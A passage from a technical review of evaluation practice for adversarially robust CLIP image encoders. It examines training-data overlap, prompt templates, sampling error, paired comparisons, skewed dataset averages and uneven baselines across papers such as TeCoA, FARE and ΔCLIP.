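Validation images in the training data probably have a negligible effect on AdvFLYP's accuracy. Its training set is a random sample of about one in 400 LAION-400M pairs. If LAION-400M contained exactly one copy of each of the 50,000 validation images, the sample would include about 125 of them, which could raise accuracy by at most 0.25 points. The training data for a model such as ΔCLIP, which is trained on much more web data, could contain far more copies. Its developers would need to search that data for near-duplicates and report accuracy without them.

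CLIP's original training set may also contain ImageNet photographs. OpenAI has not released that dataset, so outsiders can't check. Every method that starts from the same CLIP weights shares any such overlap, so it doesn't favor one over another. The overlap also doesn't make a model robust by itself, since strong attacks reduce undefended CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to about zero.

### ImageNet against unseen datasets

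Schlarmann and colleagues' ViT-L/14 models show how large an advantage a model can have on the dataset it was trained on. With training and testing at 2/255, TeCoA has a robust accuracy of 62.3% on ImageNet and FARE has 46.1%, a gap of 16.2 points. On 13 other datasets, their averages are 43.6% and 43.1%. A model's robust accuracy is its clean accuracy minus the points it loses to the attack, so TeCoA's lead on ImageNet combines the difference in clean accuracy with the difference in points lost.

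| | ImageNet | 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy: TeCoA, FARE | 80.2, 74.2 | 60.0, 67.0 |
| Points lost to the attack: TeCoA, FARE | 17.9, 28.1 | 16.4, 23.9 |
| Robust accuracy: TeCoA, FARE | 62.3, 46.1 | 43.6, 43.1 |
| TeCoA's lead from clean accuracy | +6.0 | −7.0 |
| TeCoA's lead from losing fewer points | +10.2 | +7.5 |
| TeCoA's total lead | +16.2 | +0.5 |

On unseen images, TeCoA's lead in robust accuracy nearly vanishes, mostly because its clean accuracy goes from 6 points ahead to 7 points behind. TeCoA still loses fewer points to the attack, but that advantage shrinks from 10.2 to 7.5 points, and the deficit in clean accuracy almost cancels it.

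This follows from TeCoA's loss, which pulls every picture of a class toward the same text and does nothing to preserve differences within the class. ImageNet has a class for sports cars but hardly any for particular makes and models. On Stanford Cars, which tests exactly those differences, TeCoA's clean accuracy is 50.1%, compared with 70.5% for FARE and 77.9% for undefended CLIP. The pattern is similar for flower species (51.8%, 70.6% and 79.2%) and aircraft types (14.0%, 26.7% and 31.8%). FARE is trained to preserve the whole embedding, including distinctions that ImageNet's labels don't capture.

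Even TeCoA's remaining half-point lead depends on two of the 13 datasets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, which use ImageNet class names with different kinds of pictures, such as paintings and sketches. TeCoA leads by 2.3 points on ImageNet-R and 6.9 on ImageNet-S. Without them, FARE is ahead, 42.3% to 42.1%.

However, a model doesn't always benefit from having seen the class names in training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* compares PMG-AFT, which was trained on ImageNet, with AdvFLYP under 10-step PGD at 1/255. PMG-AFT is more accurate on ImageNet itself (39.42% against 31.15%) but less accurate on all four variants tested. The variants, whose pictures look less like ImageNet's, are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-S, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, and a set of objects in unusual positions.

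Models with similar ImageNet scores can also differ greatly on other datasets. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* tests several ImageNet-trained models under AutoAttack at 4/255. Values are percentages.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | 16 other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.3 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| TGA-ZSR | 83.4 | 31.1 | 10.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.6 | 30.1 | 23.6 |

The three robust accuracies on ImageNet are within 3 points of one another, but the averages on the other datasets range from 10.3% to 23.6%. TGA-ZSR has the second-highest robust accuracy on ImageNet but only 0.5% on SUN397, a dataset of scenes.

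TGA-ZSR's clean accuracy on ImageNet is a warning sign because it is higher than the 76.2% that Radford and colleagues' best CLIP model achieved without training on the labels. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, so a defended model that beats the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images has probably learned something specific to ImageNet. TeCoA (2/255) in the FARE paper also beats the original CLIP on these images.

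### The headline of 31 points

In the abstract of the paper that introduced TeCoA, Mao and colleagues report "an average improvement of over 31 points over ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets". The figure is the gain in robust accuracy relative to undefended CLIP, averaged across all 16 datasets, not a gain on ImageNet alone or a lead over another defense. Mao and colleagues list ImageNet, the training dataset, separately from the 15 zero-shot datasets.

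Including ImageNet probably raises the average only slightly, because it is one of 16 datasets. In the FARE paper, TeCoA's robust accuracy at 2/255 is 18.7 points higher on ImageNet than its average on the other datasets. A similar difference in the original experiments would raise the 16-dataset average by 18.7/16, or about 1.2 points. Even if the gain on ImageNet had been an impossible 100 points, the gain on the other datasets would have to average about 26 points for the overall average gain to be 31. The 31-point gain is therefore good evidence that TeCoA's robustness, as measured by the original paper's attacks, carries over to unseen tasks.

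Including the training dataset in an average matters more when a paper compares two defenses, because the differences are smaller. If the FARE paper added ImageNet to the 13 datasets in its average at 2/255, TeCoA would score 44.9% and FARE 43.3%, and TeCoA's lead would grow from 0.5 to 1.6 points.

### Prompts and accuracy

Papers differ in how they describe the classes to CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues average the text embeddings of several templates for each class, while *Finetune Like You Pretrain* uses the single template "This is a photo of a [class]."

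*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* tests 13 single templates on four datasets. The model was fine-tuned on TinyImageNet with SAFT-L, the paper's proposed method, and the attack was 100-step PGD at 1/255. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the templates.

| Template | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, robust | 3 unseen datasets, clean | 3 unseen datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
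| "This is a photo of a ..." | 73.5 | 53.3 | 78.8 | 53.2 |
| "a photo of one ..." | 73.5 | 52.9 | 78.4 | 52.8 |
| "a cartoon ..." | 71.3 | 51.1 | 77.7 | 53.4 |
| "a photo of my ..." | 70.6 | 50.7 | 75.2 | 50.2 |
| "a tattoo of the ..." | 67.4 | 48.3 | 76.5 | 52.5 |

Changing the template shifts robust accuracy by up to 5.0 points on TinyImageNet and 3.4 on the unseen datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10). The gains claimed for many new defenses are about this size. An intuitive template isn't always the best one: "a cartoon ..." gives the highest robust accuracy on the unseen datasets, although their images are photographs.

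Changing the template affects the scores more than the ranking of methods. SAFT-L beats TGA-ZSR by 4.8 to 7.0 points in robust accuracy on the unseen datasets with each of the 13 templates. The template therefore matters most when comparing papers that use different ones. The paper doesn't state whether PGD attacked each template separately, so some of the robust accuracies may be too high.

Radford and colleagues gained 3.5 points of clean accuracy by averaging 80 templates, but the effect on robust accuracy is less certain. With higher clean accuracy, more images could stay correctly classified under attack. However, averaging also changes the text embeddings, and therefore how close each image is to a wrong class. Measuring the effect requires running separate attacks on the same image encoder, one with a single template and one with the average.

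A language model can describe what a class looks like, which gives more detail than inserting the class name into a fixed template. During fine-tuning, SAFT-L keeps the five descriptions closest in meaning to the class name, which removes most invented details, and pushes each training image away from all five at once. It otherwise uses TGA-ZSR's loss, so the difference between the two is mostly due to the descriptions.

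When the model is trained on TinyImageNet, the descriptions raise its robust accuracy on ImageNet from 21.1% to 22.7% under PGD and from 19.2% to 20.2% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy barely changes, from 46.5% to 46.6%. The average gain over all 15 test datasets is larger, with accuracy under PGD rising from 31.5% to 35.4%. The quality of the descriptions matters, since without the filter ImageNet accuracy under PGD is only 20.7%, slightly below TGA-ZSR's.

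### Attacking one set of prompts and scoring with another

Let $L_A$ be the classification loss with one set of prompts and $L_B$ the loss with another. An evaluator who attacks with set A finds a change $\delta_A$ that makes $L_A$ large. If the evaluator then scores the image with set B,

$$L_B(x + \delta_A) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_B(x + \delta).$$

An attack run directly on set B might have found a more damaging perturbation, so the measured accuracy can be much higher than it would be under that attack. The same problem arises when papers attack bare CLIP and then add a test-time defense for evaluation.

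In the toy example with the tabby cat, the image had a similarity of 0.255 to the cat prompt and 0.262 to the lynx prompt after the strong attack. With longer descriptions of the two animals, the same attacked image might score 0.280 for the cat and 0.270 for the lynx. The model would then count as robust on this image, although an attack that targeted the descriptions would only have to close a gap of 0.010.

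*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* demonstrates the effect on six ImageNet animal classes. It uses PGD to lower each image's similarity to one handcrafted template, and compares the image with its correct class in three ways before and after the attack.

| Measure of similarity | Images whose similarity to the correct class fell |
|---|---|
| The template used in the attack | 100% |
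| Descriptions written by a language model (CuPL) | 64.8% |
| Descriptions matched with parts of the image (WCA) | 28.6% |

With CuPL, more than a third of the images were at least as similar to their correct class after the attack as before, and some were more similar. The attack had exploited the wording of one sentence as well as the meaning of the class.

These percentages are not robust accuracies, because an image can become more similar to its correct class and still be misclassified if its similarity to a wrong class rises even more. WCA also crops the image into parts, so its result reflects a change to the image as well as to the text. The experiment shows that attacks transfer imperfectly between prompts, but it doesn't measure how many points a mismatched evaluation adds to robust accuracy.

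*Quality Text, Robust Vision* also reports partial transfer in a larger experiment, which used the class names to attack 10,000 random ImageNet images. The images' average similarity to the correct class name fell from 0.285 to 0.120, while their average similarity to a caption written for each image fell from 0.313 to 0.203. When the attack targeted the captions instead, similarity to the captions fell to 0.100 and similarity to the class names fell to 0.199.

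The mismatch probably matters less for undefended CLIP than for robust models. Undefended CLIP's class scores are often so close together that even a partly successful attack changes the prediction. An adversarially trained model's scores shift much less under attack, so it may still classify more images correctly when the attack targets the wrong text.

Attacking the prompts that the classifier uses takes no extra computation per step. The evaluator computes the text embeddings once, averages them if the classifier does, and gives the attack the same 1,000 vectors used for prediction. Attacking different prompts is justified only if the claim is about an attacker who doesn't know the operator's prompts, and the paper should then report the result as a transfer attack.

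### A strict and a weaker meaning of "zero-shot"

An ImageNet result is zero-shot in the strict sense if the developers didn't use ImageNet, or a subset such as TinyImageNet, to train the defense, decide when to stop training, or choose settings and prompts. They also need to remove copies of the test images from any web data used in training, or show that there are too few to matter.

The reason for this condition lies in the problem that Mao and colleagues posed. As *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* formalizes it, the defender has to find weights $\theta$ that work for tasks $\mathcal{T}$ not known in advance:

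$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathcal{T}}}\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

This is ordinary adversarial training with an additional average over tasks. The attacker knows the task's correct labels, while the defender knows neither the task nor its data. A test on ImageNet can estimate performance on an unknown task only if ImageNet was unknown to the defender. TeCoA and FARE train on ImageNet, so their results are zero-shot on flowers and cars but not on ImageNet. AdvFLYP nearly meets this condition but violates it by using TinyImageNet to decide when to stop training.

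The rule about settings applies to every test dataset. The number of descriptions per class in SAFT-L was chosen by comparing results on TinyImageNet and three of the paper's zero-shot test datasets. Average robust accuracy on these four datasets was 45.4% with four descriptions, 53.2% with five and 48.6% with six. The score with five descriptions is therefore likely to be somewhat optimistic for a new task.

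In its weaker and more common sense, "zero-shot" means that the model classifies an image by comparing it with class texts, without an output layer trained for those classes. Even TeCoA's ImageNet result is zero-shot by this definition. This usage is practical because anyone can give the fine-tuned encoder a new list of class names and use it immediately, which isn't possible with an ordinary supervised classifier. But the definition also covers models that have already trained on the test classes.

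Papers can avoid the ambiguity by listing the adversarial training data next to each ImageNet score. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, PMG-AFT's 37.17% would be labelled "trained on ImageNet with labels" and AdvFLYP's 29.47% "trained on web data, with early stopping on TinyImageNet". The model with the higher score is the better choice for classifying ImageNet-like photographs into ImageNet's classes. For other classes, the averages on unseen datasets are a better guide, and AdvFLYP leads there by 3.9 points.

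## Test images, sampling error and averages

Strong attacks are slow, so many CLIP papers measure robust accuracy on a sample of each test set. Schlarmann and colleagues measured every robust accuracy in their comparison of TeCoA and FARE on 1,000 images per dataset. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a later paper on robust CLIP models, used the same number. A different sample of 1,000 images would have given slightly different scores.

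### The margin of error

Suppose a model withstands the attack on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images. The standard error of that share is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives these formulas for tests of language models, but they apply to any test that scores each item as right or wrong. For TeCoA (4/255), which has 44.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet, they give:

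| Test images | Margin of error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 41.2% to 47.4% |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | 42.9% to 45.7% |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 | 43.9% to 44.7% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. Even the full validation set has a margin of error, because the formula treats the test images as a sample from a larger population, in this case all the photographs that ImageNet's organizers could have collected in the same way.

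The formula is unreliable near 0%. If a model fails on all 1,000 images, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true robust accuracy could be as high as 0.3%. A score of 0.0% for undefended CLIP therefore means a robust accuracy below about 0.3%.

The images also have to be a random sample. Many copies of the validation set store the images in one folder per class, with 50 images in each. An evaluator who takes the first 1,000 files gets only 20 classes, perhaps all of them fish and birds. Images of the same class tend to be easy or hard together, so they carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. With $m$ images per class and a correlation of $r$ between results within a class, the margin grows by a factor of

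$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\,r}.$$

With $m = 50$ and $r = 0.2$, the factor is 3.3 and the margin is about ±10 points. Miller measured a similar factor, 3.05, on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

None of these margins covers the error from a weak attack, which always pushes the score upward.

### Comparing two models on the same images

If two models have standard errors $\text{SE}_A$ and $\text{SE}_B$, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

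$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual images. It is zero if each model was tested on its own random sample, and usually positive if both were tested on the same images, because an image that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Ignoring a positive correlation makes the margin too wide. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general, since it makes a test more sensitive without new data.

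The invented example below has two models and 1,000 shared images. The totals are the same in both columns, but the overlap differs.

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | 380 | 210 |
| Only A correct | 60 | 230 |
| Only B correct | 30 | 200 |
| Neither correct | 530 | 360 |
| Accuracy of A and B | 44.0%, 41.0% | 44.0%, 41.0% |
| A's lead, with paired margin | 3.0 ± 1.9 | 3.0 ± 4.1 |

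An unpaired comparison gives a margin of ±4.3 in both cases, so A's lead could be chance. The paired comparison depends on the images where the models disagree. With $b$ images that only A classifies correctly and $c$ that only B does, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With high overlap, the models disagree on 90 images. If they were equally robust, A would be right on about half of them. McNemar's test uses this reasoning. It gives a probability of about 0.2% that a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur by chance. With low overlap, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 230 to 200 is about 16%, so the same 3-point lead is weak evidence that A is more robust.

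Each pair of results comes from the same original photograph, even though the attack alters it differently for each model. Two encoders fine-tuned from the same CLIP weights probably agree on many photographs, so their comparison would be more like the first column.

Readers can't tell from two models' published totals how many images both models classified correctly under attack. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound for a related problem, matching one model's results on clean and altered images. If the totals are $a$ and $b$ correct out of $n$, the number correct in both is at least $\max(0, a+b-n)$ and at most $\min(a,b)$. For totals of 440 and 410 out of 1,000, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 410. Authors could remove this uncertainty by publishing a list of the images each model classified correctly under attack,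 which takes one bit per image for each model.

### The same models in two papers

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced ΔCLIP, a model adversarially trained from scratch on web data, in *Double Visual Defense*. For comparison, they retested the ViT-L/14 models from the FARE paper at 4/255, using that paper's protocol of 1,000 ImageNet images and two APGD attacks.

| ImageNet, 4/255 | Schlarmann and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Change | Margin for the change |
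|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (4/255) | 44.3 | 42.5 | −1.8 | ±4.3 |
| FARE (4/255) | 33.3 | 35.4 | +2.1 | ±4.2 |
| TeCoA's lead | 11.0 | 7.1 | −3.9 | ±6.0, unpaired |

Wang and colleagues warn that their random selection of images differs from the earlier one, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable. Sampling alone could easily explain the change in each model's score. It could probably also explain the change in TeCoA's lead, but this depends on the unpublished overlap. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin for the change in the lead is ±4.3, wider than the observed 3.9. If the correlation is above about 0.6, the margin is narrower than the observed change, and something else probably contributed.

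A difference in attack strength is an unlikely cause, because a stronger attack should lower both scores, but one fell and the other rose. A small difference in image processing or prompts is more plausible. The papers also report different clean accuracies, and sampling can't explain this because both used all the validation images. TeCoA scored 75.2% in one paper and 74.9% in the other, while FARE scored 70.4% and 70.8%. TeCoA's clean lead is therefore 0.7 points smaller in the second paper, so the same cause might account for a small part of the 3.9 points.

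The other datasets show how much the choice of images matters. On Caltech101, Oxford Pets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, the two papers' robust accuracies for TeCoA (4/255) and FARE (4/255) differ by at most 0.1 points. Accuracies on two independent samples of 1,000 images would typically differ by about 2 points on each dataset. Such close agreement is very unlikely by chance, so the papers probably used the same or nearly the same images for these datasets, despite the warning about different selections. Repeating the attack on the same images seems to add hardly any error, which fits the tiny variation between random seeds in RobustBench's tests.

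CIFAR-10 is an exception, because sampling error can't explain the gap between the two papers. TeCoA (4/255) scores 37.1% in the first paper and 29.7% in the second, and FARE (4/255) scores 34.6% and 27.2%. Both fall by 7.4 points, well outside a margin of about ±4. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CIFAR images at their original 32×32 pixels. If Wang and colleagues enlarged the images to 224×224 before the attack, their attacker could change 49 times as many values, which would explain why both models did worse.

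The ImageNet results in both papers support the conclusion that TeCoA (4/255) is more robust than FARE (4/255), since even the smaller lead of 7.1 points exceeds its unpaired margin of ±4.3. If the two ImageNet samples are independent, the best estimate of the lead is the average of the two leads, about 9 points, with a margin of at most ±3. Beating the published 44.3% by 2 points on a different sample of 1,000 images is not enough to show that a new method is better than TeCoA. Researchers would need to retest TeCoA on their own sample, as Wang and colleagues did.

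### Clean accuracy on all images, robust accuracy on a sample

Schlarmann and colleagues measured clean accuracy on every test image but robust accuracy on the 1,000 sampled images. Each figure is a valid estimate, but their difference or ratio can be misleading because the sample may be easier or harder than the full set.

On a fixed set of images, the drop from clean to robust accuracy is exactly the share of images that the attack turned into errors. An image counts as robust only if the model also classifies it correctly without an attack, so no corrected predictions can offset these errors. By contrast, blurring or darkening a photograph can make a wrong prediction right, and Wei and colleagues count these corrections separately from harmful changes.

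An attack success rate is less precise when its clean and robust accuracy figures come from different sets of images. TeCoA (4/255) has 75.2% clean accuracy on all ImageNet validation images, but its clean accuracy on a random 1,000 could easily be anywhere from 72.5% to 77.9%. Its attack success rate is 41% when calculated from the published figures, but would be 39% if clean accuracy on the sample were at the bottom of that range and 43% if it were at the top. The margin of error is ±4.1 points with the mismatched figures, and would be ±3.5 points if both figures came from the same 1,000 images.

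Evaluators can fix this with almost no extra work by reporting the clean accuracy on the sampled images, which AutoAttack's first step already computes.

### PCAM and the average over 13 datasets

The mismatch produces a strange result on PCAM, a dataset of microscope images of tissue labeled tumor or no tumor. FARE (4/255) scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, at both 2/255 and 4/255. The extra 0.2 points must come from the choice of images.

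The larger problem is that a model would get 50% by guessing or by giving every image the same label, and the latter is probably close to what FARE does. A model that always predicts "no tumor" is right on half of a balanced test set, and attacks don't change its answers, so its robust accuracy is 50% at every budget although it has learned nothing about tumors. If a model's guesses vary from image to image, an attack can usually flip them. Undefended CLIP, for example, scores 52.0% on clean PCAM images and 0.0% under attack.

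FARE scores at chance on clean PCAM images, so we can't tell from its score under attack whether it is robust. PCAM still counts for one thirteenth of the average that Schlarmann and colleagues use to compare the models. The averages below are calculated from their results for individual datasets at 4/255.

| Datasets in the average | TeCoA (4/255) | FARE (4/255) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 31.9 | 32.4 | FARE by 0.5 |
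| Without PCAM | 30.9 | 31.0 | FARE by less than 0.1 |
| Without PCAM and EuroSAT | 33.1 | 32.8 | TeCoA by 0.3 |

On PCAM, TeCoA scores 50.0% on clean images and 44.0% under attack. It is no better than FARE at recognizing tumors, but its predictions vary more, so the attack can flip some of them. FARE's 6.2-point lead on PCAM under attack accounts for almost all of its lead in the average.

EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, is a milder case. FARE has 18.3% clean and 11.1% robust accuracy there, and TeCoA has 22.5% and 6.6%. Removing EuroSAT as well reverses the order, but choosing datasets after seeing the scores lets one choose the order too. It would be fairer to decide in advance to keep a dataset only if undefended CLIP does much better than chance on its clean images. That rule excludes PCAM but keeps EuroSAT, where CLIP scores 62.6%.

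Sampling error alone makes the order uncertain. With 1,000 images per dataset, each 13-dataset average has a margin of about ±0.7 points, and the unpaired margin for the difference between two averages is ±1.0. The FARE paper's claim that FARE (4/255) slightly outperforms TeCoA at 4/255 on these datasets therefore has little support. At 2/255, FARE's lead is much better supported, at 3.6 points with PCAM and 3.7 without it.

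Including PCAM can also shrink the gap between two methods' averages. In the UCAT paper's AutoAttack results over 16 datasets, UCAT averages 30.58% and TGA-ZSR 30.52%. On PCAM, UCAT scores 29.51% and TGA-ZSR 48.00%, though both score near 50% on clean PCAM images. Without PCAM, UCAT's lead grows from 0.06 to 1.3 points. PCAM also inflates FARE's average under PGD in that paper, contributing 3.1 points of the 12.81% average.

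Adding ImageNet to an average widened TeCoA's lead in the FARE paper's results at 2/255, and it can even change which method leads. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* reports AutoAttack results averaged over 15 datasets, including ImageNet and PCAM. On this average, TeCoA leads FARE by 37.6% to 37.2%. Without ImageNet, FARE leads by 37.8% to 37.5%, and removing PCAM as well increases its lead to 0.6 points. Because removing one dataset changes the leader, the average is a poor basis for choosing a method, and the individual results matter more.

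### Four ways to summarize clean and robust accuracy

Papers combine clean and robust accuracy in different ways. With $C$ for clean and $R$ for robust accuracy, the common measures besides $R$ itself are

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{R}{C}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = 1 - \frac{R}{C}, \qquad H = \frac{2CR}{C+R}.$$

The UCAT paper reports $H$, the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, for every method. $H$ lies between the two and closer to the lower one, so a model can't get a high $H$ from clean accuracy alone.

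The ranking of TeCoA and Comp-TGA, two of the methods in that paper, can reverse depending on the measure. The values are averages over 16 datasets under the paper's version of AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Measure | TeCoA | Comp-TGA | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 43.83% | 52.09% | Comp-TGA |
| Mean robust accuracy | 28.74% | 26.24% | TeCoA |
| Retained share | 65.6% | 50.4% | TeCoA |
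| Attack success rate | 34.4% | 49.6% | TeCoA |
| Harmonic mean | 34.72 | 34.90 | Comp-TGA |

The retained share and the attack success rate add up to 100%, so they rank models identically and a paper needs to report only one of them. Both measure how many of a model's correct answers survive the attack, relative to how many it had, so a high score doesn't mean high accuracy. A model with 10% clean and 9% robust accuracy retains 90% of its correct answers and would beat both models in the table. On PCAM, the published figures for FARE (4/255) give an attack success rate slightly below zero because the clean and robust accuracies come from different images.

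Robust accuracy, by contrast, leaves out Comp-TGA's 8.26-point lead in clean accuracy, which is a large omission if most images are never attacked.

The harmonic mean $H$ combines clean and robust accuracy, but it also fixes how much a gain in one offsets a loss in the other. Comp-TGA's clean accuracy is 8.3 points higher than TeCoA's, so it could match TeCoA's $H$ with 26.03% robust accuracy, 2.7 points below TeCoA's. Its robust accuracy is 2.5 points lower, so its $H$ is higher by 0.18, which is too small a lead to mean much. The trade-off that $H$ sets between clean and robust accuracy also isn't based on any particular use of the model.

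An operator who can estimate the share $q$ of images that attackers will alter has a better measure, the expected accuracy

$$(1-q)\,C + q\,R.$$

For these two models, TeCoA is more accurate overall only if $q$ is above 77%. An operator who expects fewer attacks should prefer Comp-TGA, even though three of the four summary measures favor TeCoA. This calculation needs both clean and robust accuracy, which is a practical reason to publish both alongside any summary measure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for evaluators, treats failing to report clean accuracy as a severe flaw.

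## Baselines, model size and training data

Researchers usually report how much a new defense outperforms older ones. That margin depends on how well they trained the older models, and on the encoder and training data, which often change along with the method.

### Two versions of TeCoA

Schlarmann and colleagues compared two TeCoA models that use the ViT-B/32 encoder, both trained on ImageNet at 1/255. One is the checkpoint that Mao and colleagues released. Schlarmann and colleagues trained the other with the settings they had chosen for FARE. All accuracies are percentages.

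| | Original TeCoA | Retrained TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD steps in training | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Epochs | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | AdamW |
| ImageNet, clean | 54.6 | 70.3 | 62.1 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.8 | 53.2 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 20.1 | 34.5 | 12.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| 13 other datasets, clean | 50.3 | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| 13 other datasets, 1/255 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 38.0 |

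The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. SGD uses one step size for every weight, while AdamW adapts the step to each weight. Three settings changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which matters most.

The retrained model needed no more computation than the original. Both recipes use 20 attack steps per training image in total (2 epochs of 10 steps for the retrained model and 10 epochs of 2 steps for the original), and the original needs more weight updates because it runs for more epochs.

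Retraining raises ImageNet accuracy under attack at 1/255 by 17.4 points, and 15.7 of these come from higher clean accuracy. The attack lowers the original model's accuracy by 18.8 points and the retrained model's by 17.1, so the new recipe mainly produced a better ImageNet classifier. On the other datasets, the two models have about the same accuracy at 1/255.

Suppose a new method with this encoder scores 45% on ImageNet at 1/255. It beats the original TeCoA by 9 points but trails the retrained one by 8, so a paper that simply downloaded the original checkpoint as its baseline could report a clear improvement over TeCoA. Similarly, FARE trails the original TeCoA by 3 points and the retrained one by 20. Either version would be an adequate baseline for a claim about the average on unseen datasets at 1/255.

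### Uneven tuning

Even the retrained TeCoA may not be the best version of it. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the training settings using FARE models, then used them for both methods. They wanted to show that these settings don't disadvantage TeCoA, and the table supports that, but they didn't search for the settings that suit it best.

Training FARE at 4/255 on ViT-B/32 with a tenfold higher learning rate raised ImageNet accuracy at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered average clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues deliberately kept the lower rate because of this drop, so FARE's published ImageNet scores are below what the method can reach.

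*Quality Text, Robust Vision* improves only some of its baselines. Its own method, QT-AFT, combines FARE's loss with a loss that matches attacked images to detailed generated captions. The researchers trained TeCoA with a better recipe and confirmed that it helped. They kept the original settings for PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR, although they acknowledge that TGA-ZSR's TinyImageNet setup gives worse results on ImageNet. TGA-ZSR's low average of 10.3% on the other datasets is therefore weak evidence against the method.

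The same paper's ImageNet results for TGA-ZSR also conflict. At 4/255, TGA-ZSR scores 31.1% under AutoAttack, 17.3% under 10-step PGD and 0.2% under CW. If all three tests used the same model, its true robust accuracy would be close to zero. The tests probably did not all use the same model, because clean accuracy is 83.4% in the AutoAttack test and about 70% in the other two.

Changing the training data can reverse the ranking of two baselines. Yu and colleagues report that TGA-ZSR beats FARE by 23.84 points on average under PGD at 1/255. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* reports that TGA-ZSR's average on unseen datasets is well above FARE's after training on TinyImageNet but slightly below it after training on ImageNet. A large lead over FARE may therefore mean only that FARE works poorly when trained on TinyImageNet.

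Published ImageNet scores for TeCoA with ViT-B/32, tested at 1/255, range from 16.0% to 53.2%. The lowest score is for a model trained on TinyImageNet, and the highest is for the retrained model above. The attacks also differ, but the UCAT paper reports a gap of only 1.3 points on TeCoA between 100-step PGD and its version of AutoAttack. A method that scores 40% could beat "TeCoA" by 24 points or lose to it by 13, depending on which published score is used as the baseline.

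The training recipe can also change with the attack budget. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* trains its models for 1/255 with 2-step PGD, as in the original TeCoA paper, and its models for 2/255 with 10-step PGD, as in the FARE paper. Differences between the two sets of results therefore reflect the training attack as well as the budget.

### Encoder size

The number at the end of a name such as ViT-B/32 is the side length, in pixels, of the square patches the network cuts the image into. Smaller patches preserve more detail but take more computation. The table shows ImageNet results for models trained and tested at 4/255.

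| Encoder | Patches per image | FARE, clean | FARE, robust | TeCoA, robust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 49 | 51.1 | 14.8 | – | Schlarmann and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | 196 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 32.8 | *Quality Text, Robust Vision* |
| ViT-L/14 | 256 | 64.4 | 33.2 | 42.0 | *Quality Text, Robust Vision* |
| ViT-L/14 | 256 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 44.3 | Schlarmann and colleagues |

In the FARE paper, moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raises robust accuracy from 14.8% to 33.3%. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 adds 13.2 points for FARE, 9.2 for TeCoA and 12.7 for QT-AFT, but QT-AFT and FARE differ by less than a point on ImageNet with either encoder. If a paper changes both the encoder and the method, the gain from the encoder could easily be attributed to the method.

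The two ViT-L/14 rows describe the same released models, presumably the versions trained at 4/255. The robust accuracies agree to within 2.3 points, but clean accuracy is about 6 points lower in the later paper for both FARE and TeCoA (for TeCoA, 69.3% versus 75.2%). The difference in prompts is probably one cause, since Schlarmann and colleagues averaged several templates while the later paper gives a single one. The choice of images may also contribute.

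Numerical precision may also cause differences. QT-AFT reports that attacks in 32-bit arithmetic are much stronger than attacks in 16-bit, and uses 32-bit throughout for that reason. But its retests don't show a large effect on these two models, since sampling error could explain both changes in robust accuracy.

### What separates ΔCLIP from TeCoA

Wang and colleagues claim in the ΔCLIP abstract that their model beats the best earlier models on ImageNet by about 20 points. In the results, ΔCLIP scores 60.0% at 4/255, which is 17.5 points above the 42.5% for TeCoA (4/255). With 1,000 test images, the unpaired margin of error on that difference is about ±4.3 points, so the lead is real, but "about 20" is a generous rounding.

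Much more than the method differs between the two models.

| | TeCoA (4/255) | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 (H for "huge"), about twice as many weights |
| Input size | 224×224 | 336×336 |
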